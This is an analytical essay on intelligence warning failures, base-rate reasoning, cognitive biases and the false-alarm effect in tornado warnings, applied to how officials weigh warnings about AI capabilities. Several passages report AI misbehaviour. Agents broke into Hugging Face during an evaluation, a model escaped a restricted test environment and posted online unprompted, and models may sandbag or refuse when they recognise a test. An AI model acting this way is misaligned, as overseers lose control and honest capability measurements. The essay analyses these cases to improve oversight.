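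Before the September 11 attacks, senior US officials received many reports of terrorist threats, but most pointed overseas, and few gave a time, place or method. Between January 20 and September 10, 2001, the president's daily intelligence briefings included more than 40 articles related to Osama bin Laden. The first one devoted to a possible attack inside the United States appeared on August 6. On May 24 alone, counterterrorism officials dealt with alleged plots in Yemen and Italy and a suspected cell in Canada.

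In July an FBI agent in Phoenix, Arizona, sent a memo to headquarters and to two agents in New York. He had noticed an "inordinate number" of people of interest to investigators at flight schools in the state, and suspected that bin Laden was sending students to such schools. He recommended that the FBI list the schools, contact them, discuss his theory with other intelligence agencies and seek visa information about applicants. No manager at headquarters saw the memo before September 11, not even the ones it was addressed to, and the New York office took no action.

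The Phoenix memo is less damning than it sounds. Its author was worried about bombs on aircraft and did not predict that hijackers would fly planes into buildings. The 9/11 Commission did not believe that following his advice would have uncovered the plot. But following it might have made the FBI more alert in August, when its Minneapolis office investigated Zacarias Moussaoui, a man with extremist beliefs who knew little about flying but wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747.

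The separation of offices did more harm in the case of Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, two al-Qaeda operatives who later took part in the hijackings. The agencies missed several chances to find them:

- In January 2000 the CIA tracked Mihdhar to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur, and it knew that he had a US visa. A cable in March reported that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. Several people at the CIA opened it, but nobody acted.
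- In January 2001 an informant whom the CIA and FBI shared identified another man at the Kuala Lumpur meeting as Khallad, who had helped direct the bombing of the American warship *Cole*. The CIA did not tell the FBI or resume its search for Mihdhar.
- On June 11, 2001, analysts from both agencies met the FBI agents in New York who were investigating the *Cole* bombing. An FBI analyst showed them photographs from Kuala Lumpur but believed that the rules stopped her from sharing related intelligence. A CIA analyst in the room knew about Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's trip. Nobody asked him what he knew, and he volunteered nothing. Mihdhar flew to New York on July 4.
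- In late August an FBI analyst working at the CIA found the old cables and understood them immediately. Both men went on a watchlist on August 24. Four days later a colleague at the FBI sent New York a request to find Mihdhar and marked it "routine", which gave the office 30 days to respond. The search went to one agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead before.

Kahn's objection to Wohlstetter has much less force here. The two men had used their real names in the United States, and the facts needed to start looking for them were in government files for more than a year. The Commission thought that a bigger and better search might have found them, given some luck, and that detaining them could have derailed the plot. But nothing in the files showed what they intended to do. If the agencies had pooled everything, they would have known that dangerous people were in the country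 and had reason to search for them, but they still would not have had enough information to predict the attack.

Nobody was responsible for combining the intelligence. Foreign intelligence agencies watched for threats abroad, domestic agencies waited for evidence of terrorist cells already inside the country, and no one was looking for foreigners who would enter the country to attack it. The CIA official who first reopened the Kuala Lumpur files was thinking about Southeast Asia, so he did not check whether the men were in the United States.

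A former director of CISA wrote in the Oman Observer that in 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating them. The agents carried out more than 17,000 actions before Hugging Face contained the intrusion, and OpenAI took several days to realise that they were its own. Until then, each company held only part of the evidence, Hugging Face of an attack and OpenAI of a test, so neither could have given the government an accurate account of what had happened.

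### How often is an alarm right?

Someone who has all the evidence in one place still has to decide how much to believe it. That depends partly on the base rate, which is how often the danger is present overall.

Suppose a company screens 1,000 versions of its models for a dangerous skill that 2% of them have. Its test flags 90% of the versions with the skill and wrongly flags 10% of the others.

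1. Of the 20 dangerous versions, the test flags 18 (0.9 × 20).
2. Of the 980 harmless versions, it flags 98 (0.1 × 980).
3. That makes 116 alarms, of which 18 are right, and 18/116 is about 15.5%.

So most of the alarms are false even though the test sounds accurate, because harmless versions far outnumber dangerous ones and the test wrongly flags a modest share of them. An alarm is still a good reason to test again, because it raises the probability of danger from 2% to 15.5%.

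Suppose a second team runs a different test with the same error rates on the 116 flagged versions. If the two tests' errors are independent, the second test flags an average of 16.2 of the 18 dangerous versions (0.9 × 18) and 9.8 of the 98 harmless ones (0.1 × 98). Both tests therefore flag an average of 26 versions, about 62% of which are dangerous (16.2/26).

Using odds gives the same answer more quickly. A dangerous version is nine times as likely to set off an alarm as a harmless one (90% against 10%), so each independent alarm multiplies the odds of danger by nine. The odds start at 1 to 49, rise to 9 to 49 after one alarm and reach 81 to 49 after two. But a company that waits for both tests to agree will miss more dangerous versions, on average 3.8 of the 20 instead of 2.

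The second alarm is much weaker evidence if the tests share a flaw. For example, both teams might use a simulated network with an exposed password, which lets harmless models get in easily. If the two tests always make the same mistakes, the second alarm leaves the probability at 15.5%.

Partial overlap also makes agreement between tests less reliable. Suppose the shared flaw causes half of each test's false alarms. Then 49 harmless versions set off both tests because of the flaw, and between two and three more do so by coincidence. Adding the 16.2 true alarms gives about 68 joint alarms, of which only 24% are correct. An official who hears that two teams confirmed a result should therefore ask whether they used the same tasks, software and assumptions.

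The base rate can also change. If 20% of new versions had the skill, the first test would flag 180 dangerous versions and 80 harmless ones, and a single alarm would be right 69% of the time. When capabilities rise quickly, an official who discounts alarms because past ones were wrong may be relying on an outdated base rate.

A lack of alarms needs the same treatment. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) shows this with the Japanese carriers. On November 26, 1941, the Americans picked up the last radio signals they attributed to the carrier force. Navy analysts guessed that the ships were in home waters, where they had been when their signals vanished in February and July. Blum and Paté-Cornell used American beliefs of the time to estimate how likely a fleet was to keep radio silence in each part of the Pacific. They put the probability at 80%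 both for a fleet in home waters and for one crossing the open ocean out of range of any target. It was 50% for a fleet near a likely target and 20% for one near Japan's island territories in the central Pacific.

On those figures, the silence was evidence that the carriers were not near the islands, but it gave no reason to think they were at home rather than on their way to Hawaii. Some analysts nevertheless reported "Nothing to indicate Fleet out of home waters", which was true but easy to misread. Blum and Paté-Cornell had to supply many of their numbers themselves, and they already knew about the attack. Their model is therefore more useful for teaching reasoning than for proving that analysts in 1941 should have known.

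### Noise in tests of AI models

"We found no dangerous capability" can mislead in the same way, since it means little unless the test would have revealed the capability. One common problem is saturation, which mainly causes missed jumps. A benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing models) is saturated when the best models complete nearly all of it, so their scores bunch together and can't show a jump. For example, UK AISI's easier hacking exercises barely separated Mythos Preview from older models, and an official who saw only those scores would have concluded that little had changed. The model's lead became clear only on the institute's 32-step network attack.

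Results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a skill. Better tools, clearer instructions and more computing power can raise a score. For example, UK AISI capped the length of each attempt, which may have kept its published success rate for Mythos Preview below what a well-funded attacker would achieve.

Testers can also miss a real capability by making too few attempts. If a model succeeds at a break-in 5% of the time, a tester who tries ten times has a 60% chance (0.95 to the tenth power) of honestly reporting that the model failed every time. An attacker who tries 100 times is more than 99% likely to succeed at least once.

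Giving a model too much help in a test can overstate its ability. AISLE's researchers gave small models the specific code that contained the flaws Anthropic had publicised, so the models' success is weak evidence of what they could find alone.

Small samples add noise even to a well-designed test. When UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, the model's success rate on the network attack appeared to double, from 3 in 10 attempts to 6 in 10. But if the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 37% of the time. The newer version's success on the industrial simulation was better evidence of improvement.

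A model may also behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. It might refuse a task that it would carry out for a persuasive attacker, or deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Repeating the test may not help, because the model may recognise the set-up again. In the earlier example, only 0.2 of the 20 dangerous versions would get past two independent tests on average. But if the tests miss versions because those versions recognise the set-up, both tests will miss the same 2, and testing twice will still make the company more confident. Testers can reduce this risk by making the second test look as different as possible from the first, and by checking whether the model's behaviour changes when the set-up looks more like ordinary use.

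Finally, companies often release new models and tend to call each one a breakthrough. Suppose a company would use that word for 95% of its truly dangerous advances and 80% of its ordinary ones. Hearing it would then raise the probability of danger from 2% to about 2.4%, which is too small a change to merit an official's attention. Independent measurements would help, but they often come late or not at all. An official could ignore every launch announcement and miss very little, as long as messages with test results arrived through another channel.

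## Why do analysts and officials disbelieve good evidence?

In 1973, Israeli intelligence officers watched the Egyptian and Syrian armies gather at the front in unprecedented numbers and read repeated warnings, but still concluded that war was unlikely. Egypt and Syria attacked on October 6, Yom Kippur. American officers in 1941, by contrast, never saw the Japanese fleet before it attacked Pearl Harbor.

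### The 1973 Yom Kippur War

Israel had a small regular army and relied on calling up reservists before an enemy struck. The Agranat Commission (1974), a government inquiry led by the chief justice, investigated why the call-up came so late. It put much of the blame on "the conception", the assumption that Egypt would not go to war until its air force could strike deep inside Israel and paralyse the main airfields, and that Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt.

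The conception had once been reasonable. Israel had destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground in 1967, and Egyptian leaders had good reason not to fight again without better aircraft. But President Anwar Sadat then settled on a smaller war that didn't require long-range bombers. His army would cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip of land under the protection of anti-aircraft missiles, and he would use the shock to restart diplomacy.

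Analysts interpreted each new sign to fit the conception. They explained Syria's build-up as defensive and Egypt's as an exercise like those it had held before. The exercise was a good cover story because most Egyptian officers believed it. Two days before the attack, at least 93% of them did not know it was coming, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War*. An eavesdropper would therefore probably have heard them talking sincerely about an exercise.

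Then Soviet aircraft began evacuating the families of Soviet advisers from Egypt and Syria, which was much harder to explain. On Friday, October 5, the analysts began to lose confidence, but they still rated the probability of war as low, or even "lower than low". Keinon reported in *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* that an officer was reprimanded for warning that Syria would attack.

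The attack surprised American analysts too. In a review that December, the US intelligence community found that they had often worked from the day's reports, hastily comparing them with the previous day's. This method can lose evidence that builds up over several days. Suppose an analyst gives war a 5% chance, which is odds of 1 to 19. Three signs then arrive on different days, each three times as likely if an attack is coming as if it isn't. One sign raises the probability to about 14%. An analyst who dismisses each sign before the next arrives starts again from 5% each time and never gets above about 14%. If the signs are independent, keeping all three multiplies the odds by 27, which raises the probability to about 59%.

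An earlier alarm had also made the conception look stronger. In the spring of 1973, Israel received warnings that Egypt would attack in May. General David Elazar, the chief of staff, took them seriously, and the army called up some reservists and moved equipment forward, which cost millions of dollars. General Eliyahu Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war unlikely. When no attack came, Zeira appeared to have been right. But the lack of an attack was weak evidence for his view, because Sadat might have postponed an attack or reacted to Israel's preparations.

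Zeira had also assured the army that he could always give enough notice for an orderly call-up. The Agranat Commission found no grounds for this promise, but the army had relied on it so completely that it had no detailed plan for its regular troops to hold both fronts alone. Zeira's confidence in the conception also made him less likely to find evidence against it, because he chose not to use some additional measures that might have produced important information.

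The warning that changed Zeira's mind came from Ashraf Marwan, a well-placed Egyptian and the son-in-law of the late president Gamal Abdel Nasser. Late on October 5, Marwan met the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, in London and told him that war would begin the next day. At about 4:30 the next morning, Zeira notified his superiors that the attack would start at 6 p.m. It started at about 2 p.m., so the army had about nine and a half hours to prepare. Zeira later argued that Marwan had been a double agent, but Marwan's defenders in the Mossad rejected this.

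The Agranat Commission held that Elazar should have recommended a partial mobilisation at the start of that week and an extensive one by Friday morning. Even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear, what the two armies could do was reason enough to prepare. The Commission recommended removing Elazar, Zeira and Zeira's head of research from their posts. It also criticised the system of having only one organisation assess intelligence, because ministers never received a second opinion.

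The inquiry found that Defence Minister Moshe Dayan had acted reasonably in following his professional advisers, and it praised Prime Minister Golda Meir for ordering a full mobilisation on the Saturday morning. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* criticises the inquiry for concentrating on career officers and sparing the politicians. The public was less forgiving, and Meir's government fell after the report was published, as Israel State Archives' *Golda Meir's Government and the Agranat Report, April 1974* recounts.

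### The Hamas plan that Israel already had

Fifty years later, Israeli intelligence had better evidence than troop movements. More than a year before Hamas attacked from Gaza on October 7, 2023, Israeli intelligence obtained a Hamas battle plan of about 40 pages, which it code-named Jericho Wall. According to a New York Times report in November 2023, the plan called for Hamas to fire a barrage of rockets, use drones to knock out the cameras and remote-controlled guns along the border, and then send gunmen across on foot, on motorcycles and by paraglider. The attack followed the plan closely.

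Israeli officers had judged that Hamas could not carry out its attack plan. In July 2023 an analyst in the army's signals intelligence unit warned that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the plan, but a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary.

In February 2025, the Israeli army published summaries of its inquiries into the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. They describe a long-held belief that Hamas was deterred, wanted quiet and could manage only a limited raid. The night before the attack, officers noticed several unusual signs, including Hamas members activating Israeli SIM cards, and found harmless explanations for them. The army was investigating itself, and it did not examine the government's decisions.

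Officers were right to ask whether Hamas could carry out the plan, since armed groups write many plans that they never use. But they should have asked again when Hamas began to practise it. In 1973 the main error was about Egypt's intentions. The error about Hamas's ability is closer to the one that could lead officials to dismiss a capability warning, because they may understand exactly what an attacker would do with an AI model and still not believe that the model is good enough.

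### Four biases behind the failures

In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, written for the CIA, Richards Heuer (1999) applied psychology experiments to intelligence work. He argued that people tend to see what they expect to see, and that this matters more than any tendency to see what they want to see. In one experiment, psychologists briefly showed people playing cards, some in the wrong colours, such as red spades. People identified the altered cards more slowly and less accurately, even after they knew that the pack contained them.

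Each of the four biases below could also affect an official who reads about an AI model. The AI examples are analogies, and the officials in them are invented.

**Anchoring** means staying too close to a starting estimate. In an experiment described in Heuer's chapter *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, people guessed what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. Those who had to start from 10% answered 25% on average, while those who started from 65% averaged 45%. In another experiment, people looked at a blurred picture that slowly came into focus. The blurrier the picture was at first and the longer they looked at it, the clearer it had to become before they recognised it. Heuer concluded that an analyst who has followed a problem since the evidence was unclear may be at a disadvantage compared with someone who first sees it later. Zeira had been in his post for only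 a year, but he had inherited the conception from his predecessors.

Suppose an official learns in January that models complete a simulated break-in 5% of the time, and in June a developer reports 60%. The official suspects a fluke and plans for 25%, then discounts the next result in the same way. Each adjustment is in the right direction, but if capabilities keep rising quickly, the official falls further behind.

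**Confirmation bias** is the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief and to discount evidence against it. The psychologist Peter Wason gave people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to find the rule behind the sequence by proposing other sequences. Most people guessed something like "ascending even numbers" and proposed more sequences that fitted their guess. The real rule was any three ascending numbers, so proposing 3, 5, 9 would have shown them that their guess was wrong. Only 6 of 29 people gave the right rule the first time they announced an answer, and none of 51 did in a later repeat.

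Heuer pointed out that many of the warning signs on lists used to predict an attack also fit a bluff. Similarly, an official who believes that AI companies exaggerate dangers for publicity might dismiss a dramatic claim as hype and take a cautious one to mean that the model is weak. The official might also see holding the model back as a stunt, and releasing it as proof that it was safe all along. Since nothing the company does could change this official's mind, its behaviour is a poor test of the belief. A better test would be to ask a laboratory with no stake in the company to repeat its experiment.

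**Mirror-imaging** means assuming that other people will act as you would in their place. When American analysts saw what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa in 1977, many dismissed it because they thought South Africa had no enemy it could usefully attack with a nuclear weapon. In 1998, experts expected fear of US sanctions to stop India from testing nuclear weapons, but India tested them anyway. Before the 1973 war, Israeli analysts similarly assumed that Egypt would fight only the kind of war that Israel would have considered worth fighting.

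An official could make a similar mistake by dismissing a hacking model that usually fails, because no ministry would buy software that unreliable, even though criminals have different standards. The official might also think of the model as a human expert and assume that anything so bad at everyday office work could not be a good hacker.

**Treating the absence of precedent as evidence** is the bias most relevant to new technology. People judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can imagine it. Heuer's example is the break-up of the Soviet Union, which was hard to imagine because nobody had experienced anything similar. People also underestimate what is missing from the information they have. Researchers gave experienced mechanics a chart of reasons why a car might not start but left out three of its main branches. The mechanics should have assigned all the missing cases to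 "other problems", but they increased their estimate for that category by only about half the correct amount.

A lack of precedent is sometimes good evidence that an event is unlikely. If many people have had a weapon for ten years and nobody has used it, an official has some reason to expect that nobody will use it soon. But an official who doubts a warning because no AI model has ever shut down a power grid is relying on weak evidence if models only became able to attempt it last month.

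Some precedents never reach the people who need them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, fifteen Republican state attorneys general called the event unprecedented. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* lists several earlier incidents that drew little official response. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its Claude Code tool to automate 80 to 90% of the work in several successful operations. In April 2026, the company disclosed, deep inside a 244-page document, that Mythos Preview had escaped from a restricted test environment and posted on public web pages without being told to.

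One commentator, Digital Spirits, suspects that the July break-in got attention largely because the companies stressed that it mattered. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI's model had developed a way to exploit a previously unknown flaw, which gave officials some reason to treat the break-in as more serious than what came before.

### Do the standard remedies work?

Heuer's best-known remedy is the analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH. In simplified form, the analyst takes these steps:

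1. List all the plausible explanations and the relevant evidence.
2. Draw a table with a column for each explanation and a row for each piece of evidence.
3. Mark whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation.
4. Set aside evidence that fits every explanation equally well.
5. Choose the explanation with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most in its favour.
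6. Check which assumptions the conclusion depends on, and decide what future evidence would change it.

Checking each piece of evidence against competing explanations might have helped Israeli analysts in October 1973. Egypt's troop build-up fitted both an exercise and an attack, but the Soviet evacuation of families was hard to reconcile with an exercise. American and British intelligence manuals recommend this method, but few researchers have tested it properly.

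*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports one of the better tests of this method, known as ACH. Fifty working British analysts were randomly assigned either to learn and use ACH or to work however they liked. They had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 characteristics such as his language. They also knew each tribe's share of the population (the base rate). The correct answer was a tribe with a 46% probability, and the next most likely had 31%.

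| What the analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Considered which evidence best separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how far the answer depended on their assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Applied their own scoring rule consistently | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |

ACH made the analysts' work look more rigorous without making their answers noticeably better. Only 5 of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule of counting just the evidence against each tribe. The method also doesn't cover base rates, which probably explains why so few analysts used the population figures.

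The experiment was small. The difference in correct answers was about 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 24 points worse with ACH to 29 points better. Dhami and colleagues argue that ACH should be even less likely to help with messier real problems. But ACH is meant to loosen people's attachment to an early view, and this experiment could not show much about whether it does. The population figures favoured one tribe from the start, but the analysts received all the evidence together, so they did not form a view first and then meet evidence against it.

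Other experiments tested more directly whether analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) reduces confirmation bias. Dhami and colleagues describe one with 24 participants in which ACH reduced the bias among people with no experience of analysis but not among experienced people, partly because the experienced people were less biased to begin with. Another researcher tested the version of ACH that the Cabinet Office teaches British intelligence staff, using a scenario adapted from the intelligence about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion. She found no statistically significant effect on confirmation bias, though her experiment had less than an even chance of detecting a medium-sized benefit. The possibility of deception had the largest effect on how credible her participants found a piece of information.

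Combining several people's estimates has better evidence behind it. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, examined the probabilities that the same group of British analysts gave for the four tribes. Many analysts' figures broke basic rules, such as that the four probabilities must add up to 100%. Correcting the figures and then averaging them across analysts cut the error by 61%. A government office could easily ask five people to write down a probability separately before they discuss a warning, then average the answers. Averaging won't help much if all five share a false assumption, as Israeli analysts did in 1973.

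A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against the prevailing view. Heuer recommends using one to expose hidden assumptions, but he offers no test of the technique and admits that it has a controversial history in intelligence agencies. In laboratory studies, groups generally make better decisions with an assigned critic than without one. Experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth suggest that a person who sincerely disagrees stimulates more original thinking than someone assigned to disagree.

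The most discouraging example is Israel, whose military intelligence service created a permanent devil's advocate office after the surprise attack of 1973. The office still existed in 2023, when Hamas's attack surprised Israel again. An organisation can therefore employ official dissenters and still hold a mistaken belief for years. Colleagues can easily discount disagreement from someone whose job is to disagree. One failure doesn't show that the office was useless, since the office may have prevented others that nobody knows about.

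Individuals can also use a simpler technique, which is to imagine how they would have reacted if the evidence had pointed the other way. In an experiment that Dhami and colleagues cite, people told to do this were less inclined to dismiss conflicting evidence. An official about to reject a developer's alarming test because it involved only ten attempts could ask whether ten reassuring attempts would have seemed like enough.

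### Betts against Dahl

The political scientist Richard Betts doubted that any such remedy could solve the problem. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), he argued that intelligence failures are inevitable because evidence is ambiguous, judgement wavers, and reforms decay over time. He blamed the major failures mainly on the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, and less on analysts missing relevant facts. He thought that most proposed reforms, including devil's advocates and worst-case analysis, either demanded too much of leaders' time or were likely to create new problems while solving old ones. The May 1973 call-up illustrates the trouble with worst-case analysis, because preparing for every possible attack is expensive and each quiet month makes the next call-up harder to justify.

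Erik Dahl was more hopeful. He compared failed and successful surprise attacks, and his findings suggested that defenders can stop an attack if they have precise tactical warning and receptive leaders. Burkett (2017), reviewing Dahl's book in a CIA journal, presented it as an attempt to improve on the classic works of Wohlstetter and Betts.

The Battle of Midway is Dahl's best military case. Six months after Pearl Harbor, American codebreakers could read enough of the Japanese naval code to learn that a fleet would attack a place the Japanese called AF. To confirm that AF was Midway, they had the island report by radio that its water plant had broken down. They soon decrypted a Japanese message saying AF was short of water. Admiral Chester Nimitz believed his codebreakers, sent his carriers to ambush the fleet, and won the battle.

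Neither theory fits 1973 perfectly. The analysts themselves were wrong and the politicians mostly accepted their advice, which is hard to reconcile with Betts's emphasis on leaders. Elazar is a better example for Betts, because he had enough evidence to ask for reserves earlier and didn't. On the last morning, Israel had both things Dahl considers necessary, a warning that named the day and a prime minister who acted on it. They came too late to prevent the surprise, though the mobilisation helped Israel to recover. Dahl's theory therefore needs a third condition of enough lead time to act.

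The failure of October 2023 is also hard to blame solely on imprecise warning or solely on unreceptive commanders. The Jericho Wall plan described the method of attack in detail but gave no date, so it was not the precise tactical warning Dahl has in mind. Yet a receptive commander would not have needed a date to strengthen the border after Hamas rehearsed the plan.

Other cases support Betts more strongly. In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Borer, Twining and Burkett argue that US intelligence produced unambiguous warnings of the Korean War, the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the Tet Offensive, a wave of communist attacks across South Vietnam in 1968. In each case, presidents and defence leaders largely failed to recognise the warning because they were pursuing other policies, some of which conflicted with it. Abraham Ben-Zvi found something similar in five surprise attacks that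 Heuer discusses. Whenever specific signs of an attack contradicted leaders' broader assumptions, the leaders trusted their assumptions.

Ben-Zvi studied only failures, however, so his cases cannot show how often specific signs change people's minds. Dahl has an advantage here because he included successes. The weak point in his theory is receptivity, which is hard to measure in advance, though easy to recognise afterwards. If a researcher calls leaders receptive only because they acted, the claim that receptive leaders act is circular. Dahl's theory would be more useful if it could predict, before a warning arrives, who will listen.

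Betts and Dahl can both be right, because many failures may be preventable even if not all are. A developer is also better placed than most intelligence services to supply the precision that Dahl considers essential. CAISI can repeat a hacking test to check the result, whereas nobody could run a test to find out whether Sadat meant to attack. Repeatable tests make it harder for an official to deny what the model can do, though the official may still resist the conclusion if it threatens an existing policy. The Treasury, however, called in the banks over Mythos despite the Trump administration's hands-off policy on AI.

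## Do false alarms make later warnings less believed?

An official who has prepared for a danger that never came may be slower to act on the next warning. This perhaps happened to Israel's military leaders after they called up reservists for nothing in May 1973. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, in *Cry Wolf* (1984), called this loss of credibility the false alarm effect. It is a major source of warning fatigue, a fall in belief or response caused by repeated warnings. Governments will soon ignore a developer that reports every worrying test result if the effect is strong, but if it is weak, a developer that keeps quiet to protect its credibility takes a risk for little benefit.

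### Breznitz's experiments

Breznitz threatened people with an electric shock in the laboratory. In one series of experiments, they received three successive warnings before the shock was due and had three minutes to protect themselves. He measured both fear and protective behaviour, because someone who no longer fears a siren may still take shelter. After a false alarm, people reacted less to the next threat on both measures, and he considered the effect strong and reliable. However, nobody can work out from a drop in fear of a laboratory shock how many households will ignore a real siren.

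Breznitz also tried to restore credibility by explaining what had caused the false alarms. Later research on warning systems for car drivers suggests this may help. LeClerc (2014), reviewing that research in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, reports that people tolerated a false alarm better when they could recognise its cause. For example, if a driver can see that a parked lorry set off the alarm, the alarm is no reason to think the system is broken.

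### Tornado warnings

The best field evidence comes from tornado warnings in the United States, because the National Weather Service issues many of them and records how each one turns out. Its false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado follows, is about 75% nationally.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 in places with different false alarm ratios. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, they estimated that a tornado would kill 12 to 29% more people and injure 14 to 32% more, other things being equal. But they had no data on whether anyone ignored a warning. Places with many false alarms may also have more dangerous tornadoes for reasons their statistics did not capture.

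For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 people in 17 counties about what they had done during a recent tornado or tornado warning. They telephoned households between 2008 and 2010, within about a month of each event. Residents of counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter. On the study's figures, if the share of warnings that are false alarms is ten percentage points higher in a county, the odds that a resident shelters rather than doing nothing are about 39% lower. If 60 of every 100 people would otherwise have sheltered and the rest done nothing, about 48 would shelter.

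That is a large effect, but the evidence for it is fragile. The response rate was only 11%, and nearly a third of those interviewed were over 65. The study also covered only 17 counties, each with a single false alarm ratio, so its 804 interviews provide much less information about the ratio's effect than they seem to. Trainor and colleagues themselves urged caution.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto, in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect. In two pairs of online surveys in 2016, they asked about 4,000 people in 12 southeastern states whether they had taken action after receiving a tornado alert. A ten-point rise in the county's false alarm ratio was associated with 6% higher odds of taking action in one pair and 3% higher odds in the other, differences that chance could easily explain. The comparable figure from Trainor and colleagues, for any kind of protective action, is 18% lower odds. The 95%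 confidence intervals from Lim and colleagues extend only to 3% and 6% lower odds, so the two studies conflict.

People in counties with more tornado warnings were also no less likely to act on them, which is evidence against the idea that frequent warnings alone wear people out.

### Why do the tornado studies disagree?

One reason is that people don't know how often the warnings are wrong. Lim and colleagues' survey respondents thought that 39% of local warnings were false alarms, when the average in their counties was 87 or 88%. Their estimates barely correlated with the true figures. The Weather Service does not tell the public when a warning was false, or why.

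This makes the result from Trainor and colleagues puzzling, because the actual false alarm ratio predicted whether people took shelter but their impression of it did not. Residents may pick up habits from neighbours and local broadcasters without counting false alarms. The 17 counties may also have differed in some other way that affected behaviour. Lim and colleagues found that people who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to take action, perhaps because people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms and also respond to more warnings.

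The range of false alarm ratios in a study may also affect its results, because going from 85% to 95% false alarms may change behaviour less than going from 50% to 60%. In the southeastern surveys, about 30% of people lived in counties where every recorded warning had been a false alarm.

The studies also measured different things, including deaths, recent behaviour, more distant memories and intentions. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) linked both false alarms and missed tornadoes to lower trust in the Weather Service, and lower trust to weaker intentions to respond to hypothetical warnings. In the southeastern surveys, by contrast, 58% of people said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions. Intentions are weak evidence because people can easily say they will respond to a warning and then not do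 it.

People also disagree about what a false alarm is. The Weather Service counts a warning as false if the tornado touches down outside the stated area or time, but a family that watches the tornado pass two miles away may consider the event a near miss and be glad they were warned. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning that did not come true, and 35% described a warning given without good cause, including a few who thought forecasters had lied. It is plausible but unproven that people who blame bad luck are more forgiving than people who blame the forecaster. In this study, people's definitions did not predict whether they took protective action.

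False alarms probably reduce response to later warnings somewhat, but a few seem unlikely to ruin a warning system. Most people who evacuate unnecessarily for one hurricane will leave again for another, according to research that LeClerc reviews. Trying to avoid false alarms can also shorten the notice people get. While the Weather Service was concentrating on reducing them, the average notice before a tornado fell from 15 minutes in 2011 to eight in 2015, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

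### Does adding a probability preserve trust?

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, varied the false alarm rate in an experiment, so other differences between places could not explain the results. They had students run an imaginary road-maintenance company for 60 winter nights and analysed the results of 354 of the students. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night brought a $5,000 penalty. Salting therefore made sense whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%.

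Most of the students received advice from a computer, which used a different threshold for recommending salting in each group. Some of them also saw the probability of freezing. The temperature fell to freezing on 18 of the 60 nights. The counts of missed nights in the table follow from the figures in LeClerc's dissertation.

| Chance of freezing at which the computer advised salt | Nights it advised salt | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Trust with advice alone (1 to 6) | Trust with advice and probability (1 to 6) |
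|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 2.69 | 2.77 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 2.57 | 2.94 |

Raising the threshold from 20% to 40% eliminated 21 false alarms but added nine misses. Raising it only to 30% did not significantly improve trust, compliance or the quality of decisions.

Showing the probability worked better. At the 20% threshold, it reduced the expected cost of the students' decisions from about $1,050 to $991 a night, compared with $920 for someone who always followed the advice. Students who saw the probability also followed the advice more often. Their gain in trust was not quite statistically significant at that threshold, but it was across all four thresholds together. Average trust stayed below the middle of the scale in every group, so even students who saw the probability still distrusted the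 computer on average.

*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) found a larger benefit in a similar game. In one version, students played 100 rounds, and in each they could pay 75 tokens to avoid a possible loss of 100. The loss came up in half of the rounds on average, so a student without a forecast did best by taking the risk. A warning was therefore useful only if it persuaded the student to pay. When paying was the better choice, students paid 62% of the time if they saw only a recommendation, 88% if they saw only the probability, and 82% if they saw both. In every format, false alarms made students less willing to follow later warnings, but the effect was greatest when they saw only a recommendation.

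In a second experiment, Bolton and Katok told some students how the computer arrived at its recommendations. This did not help as much as giving them the probability. The explanation was also a general one, whereas Breznitz explained why particular alarms had been false. A developer that has raised a false alarm should therefore not expect a general description of its testing methods to restore belief in its warnings.

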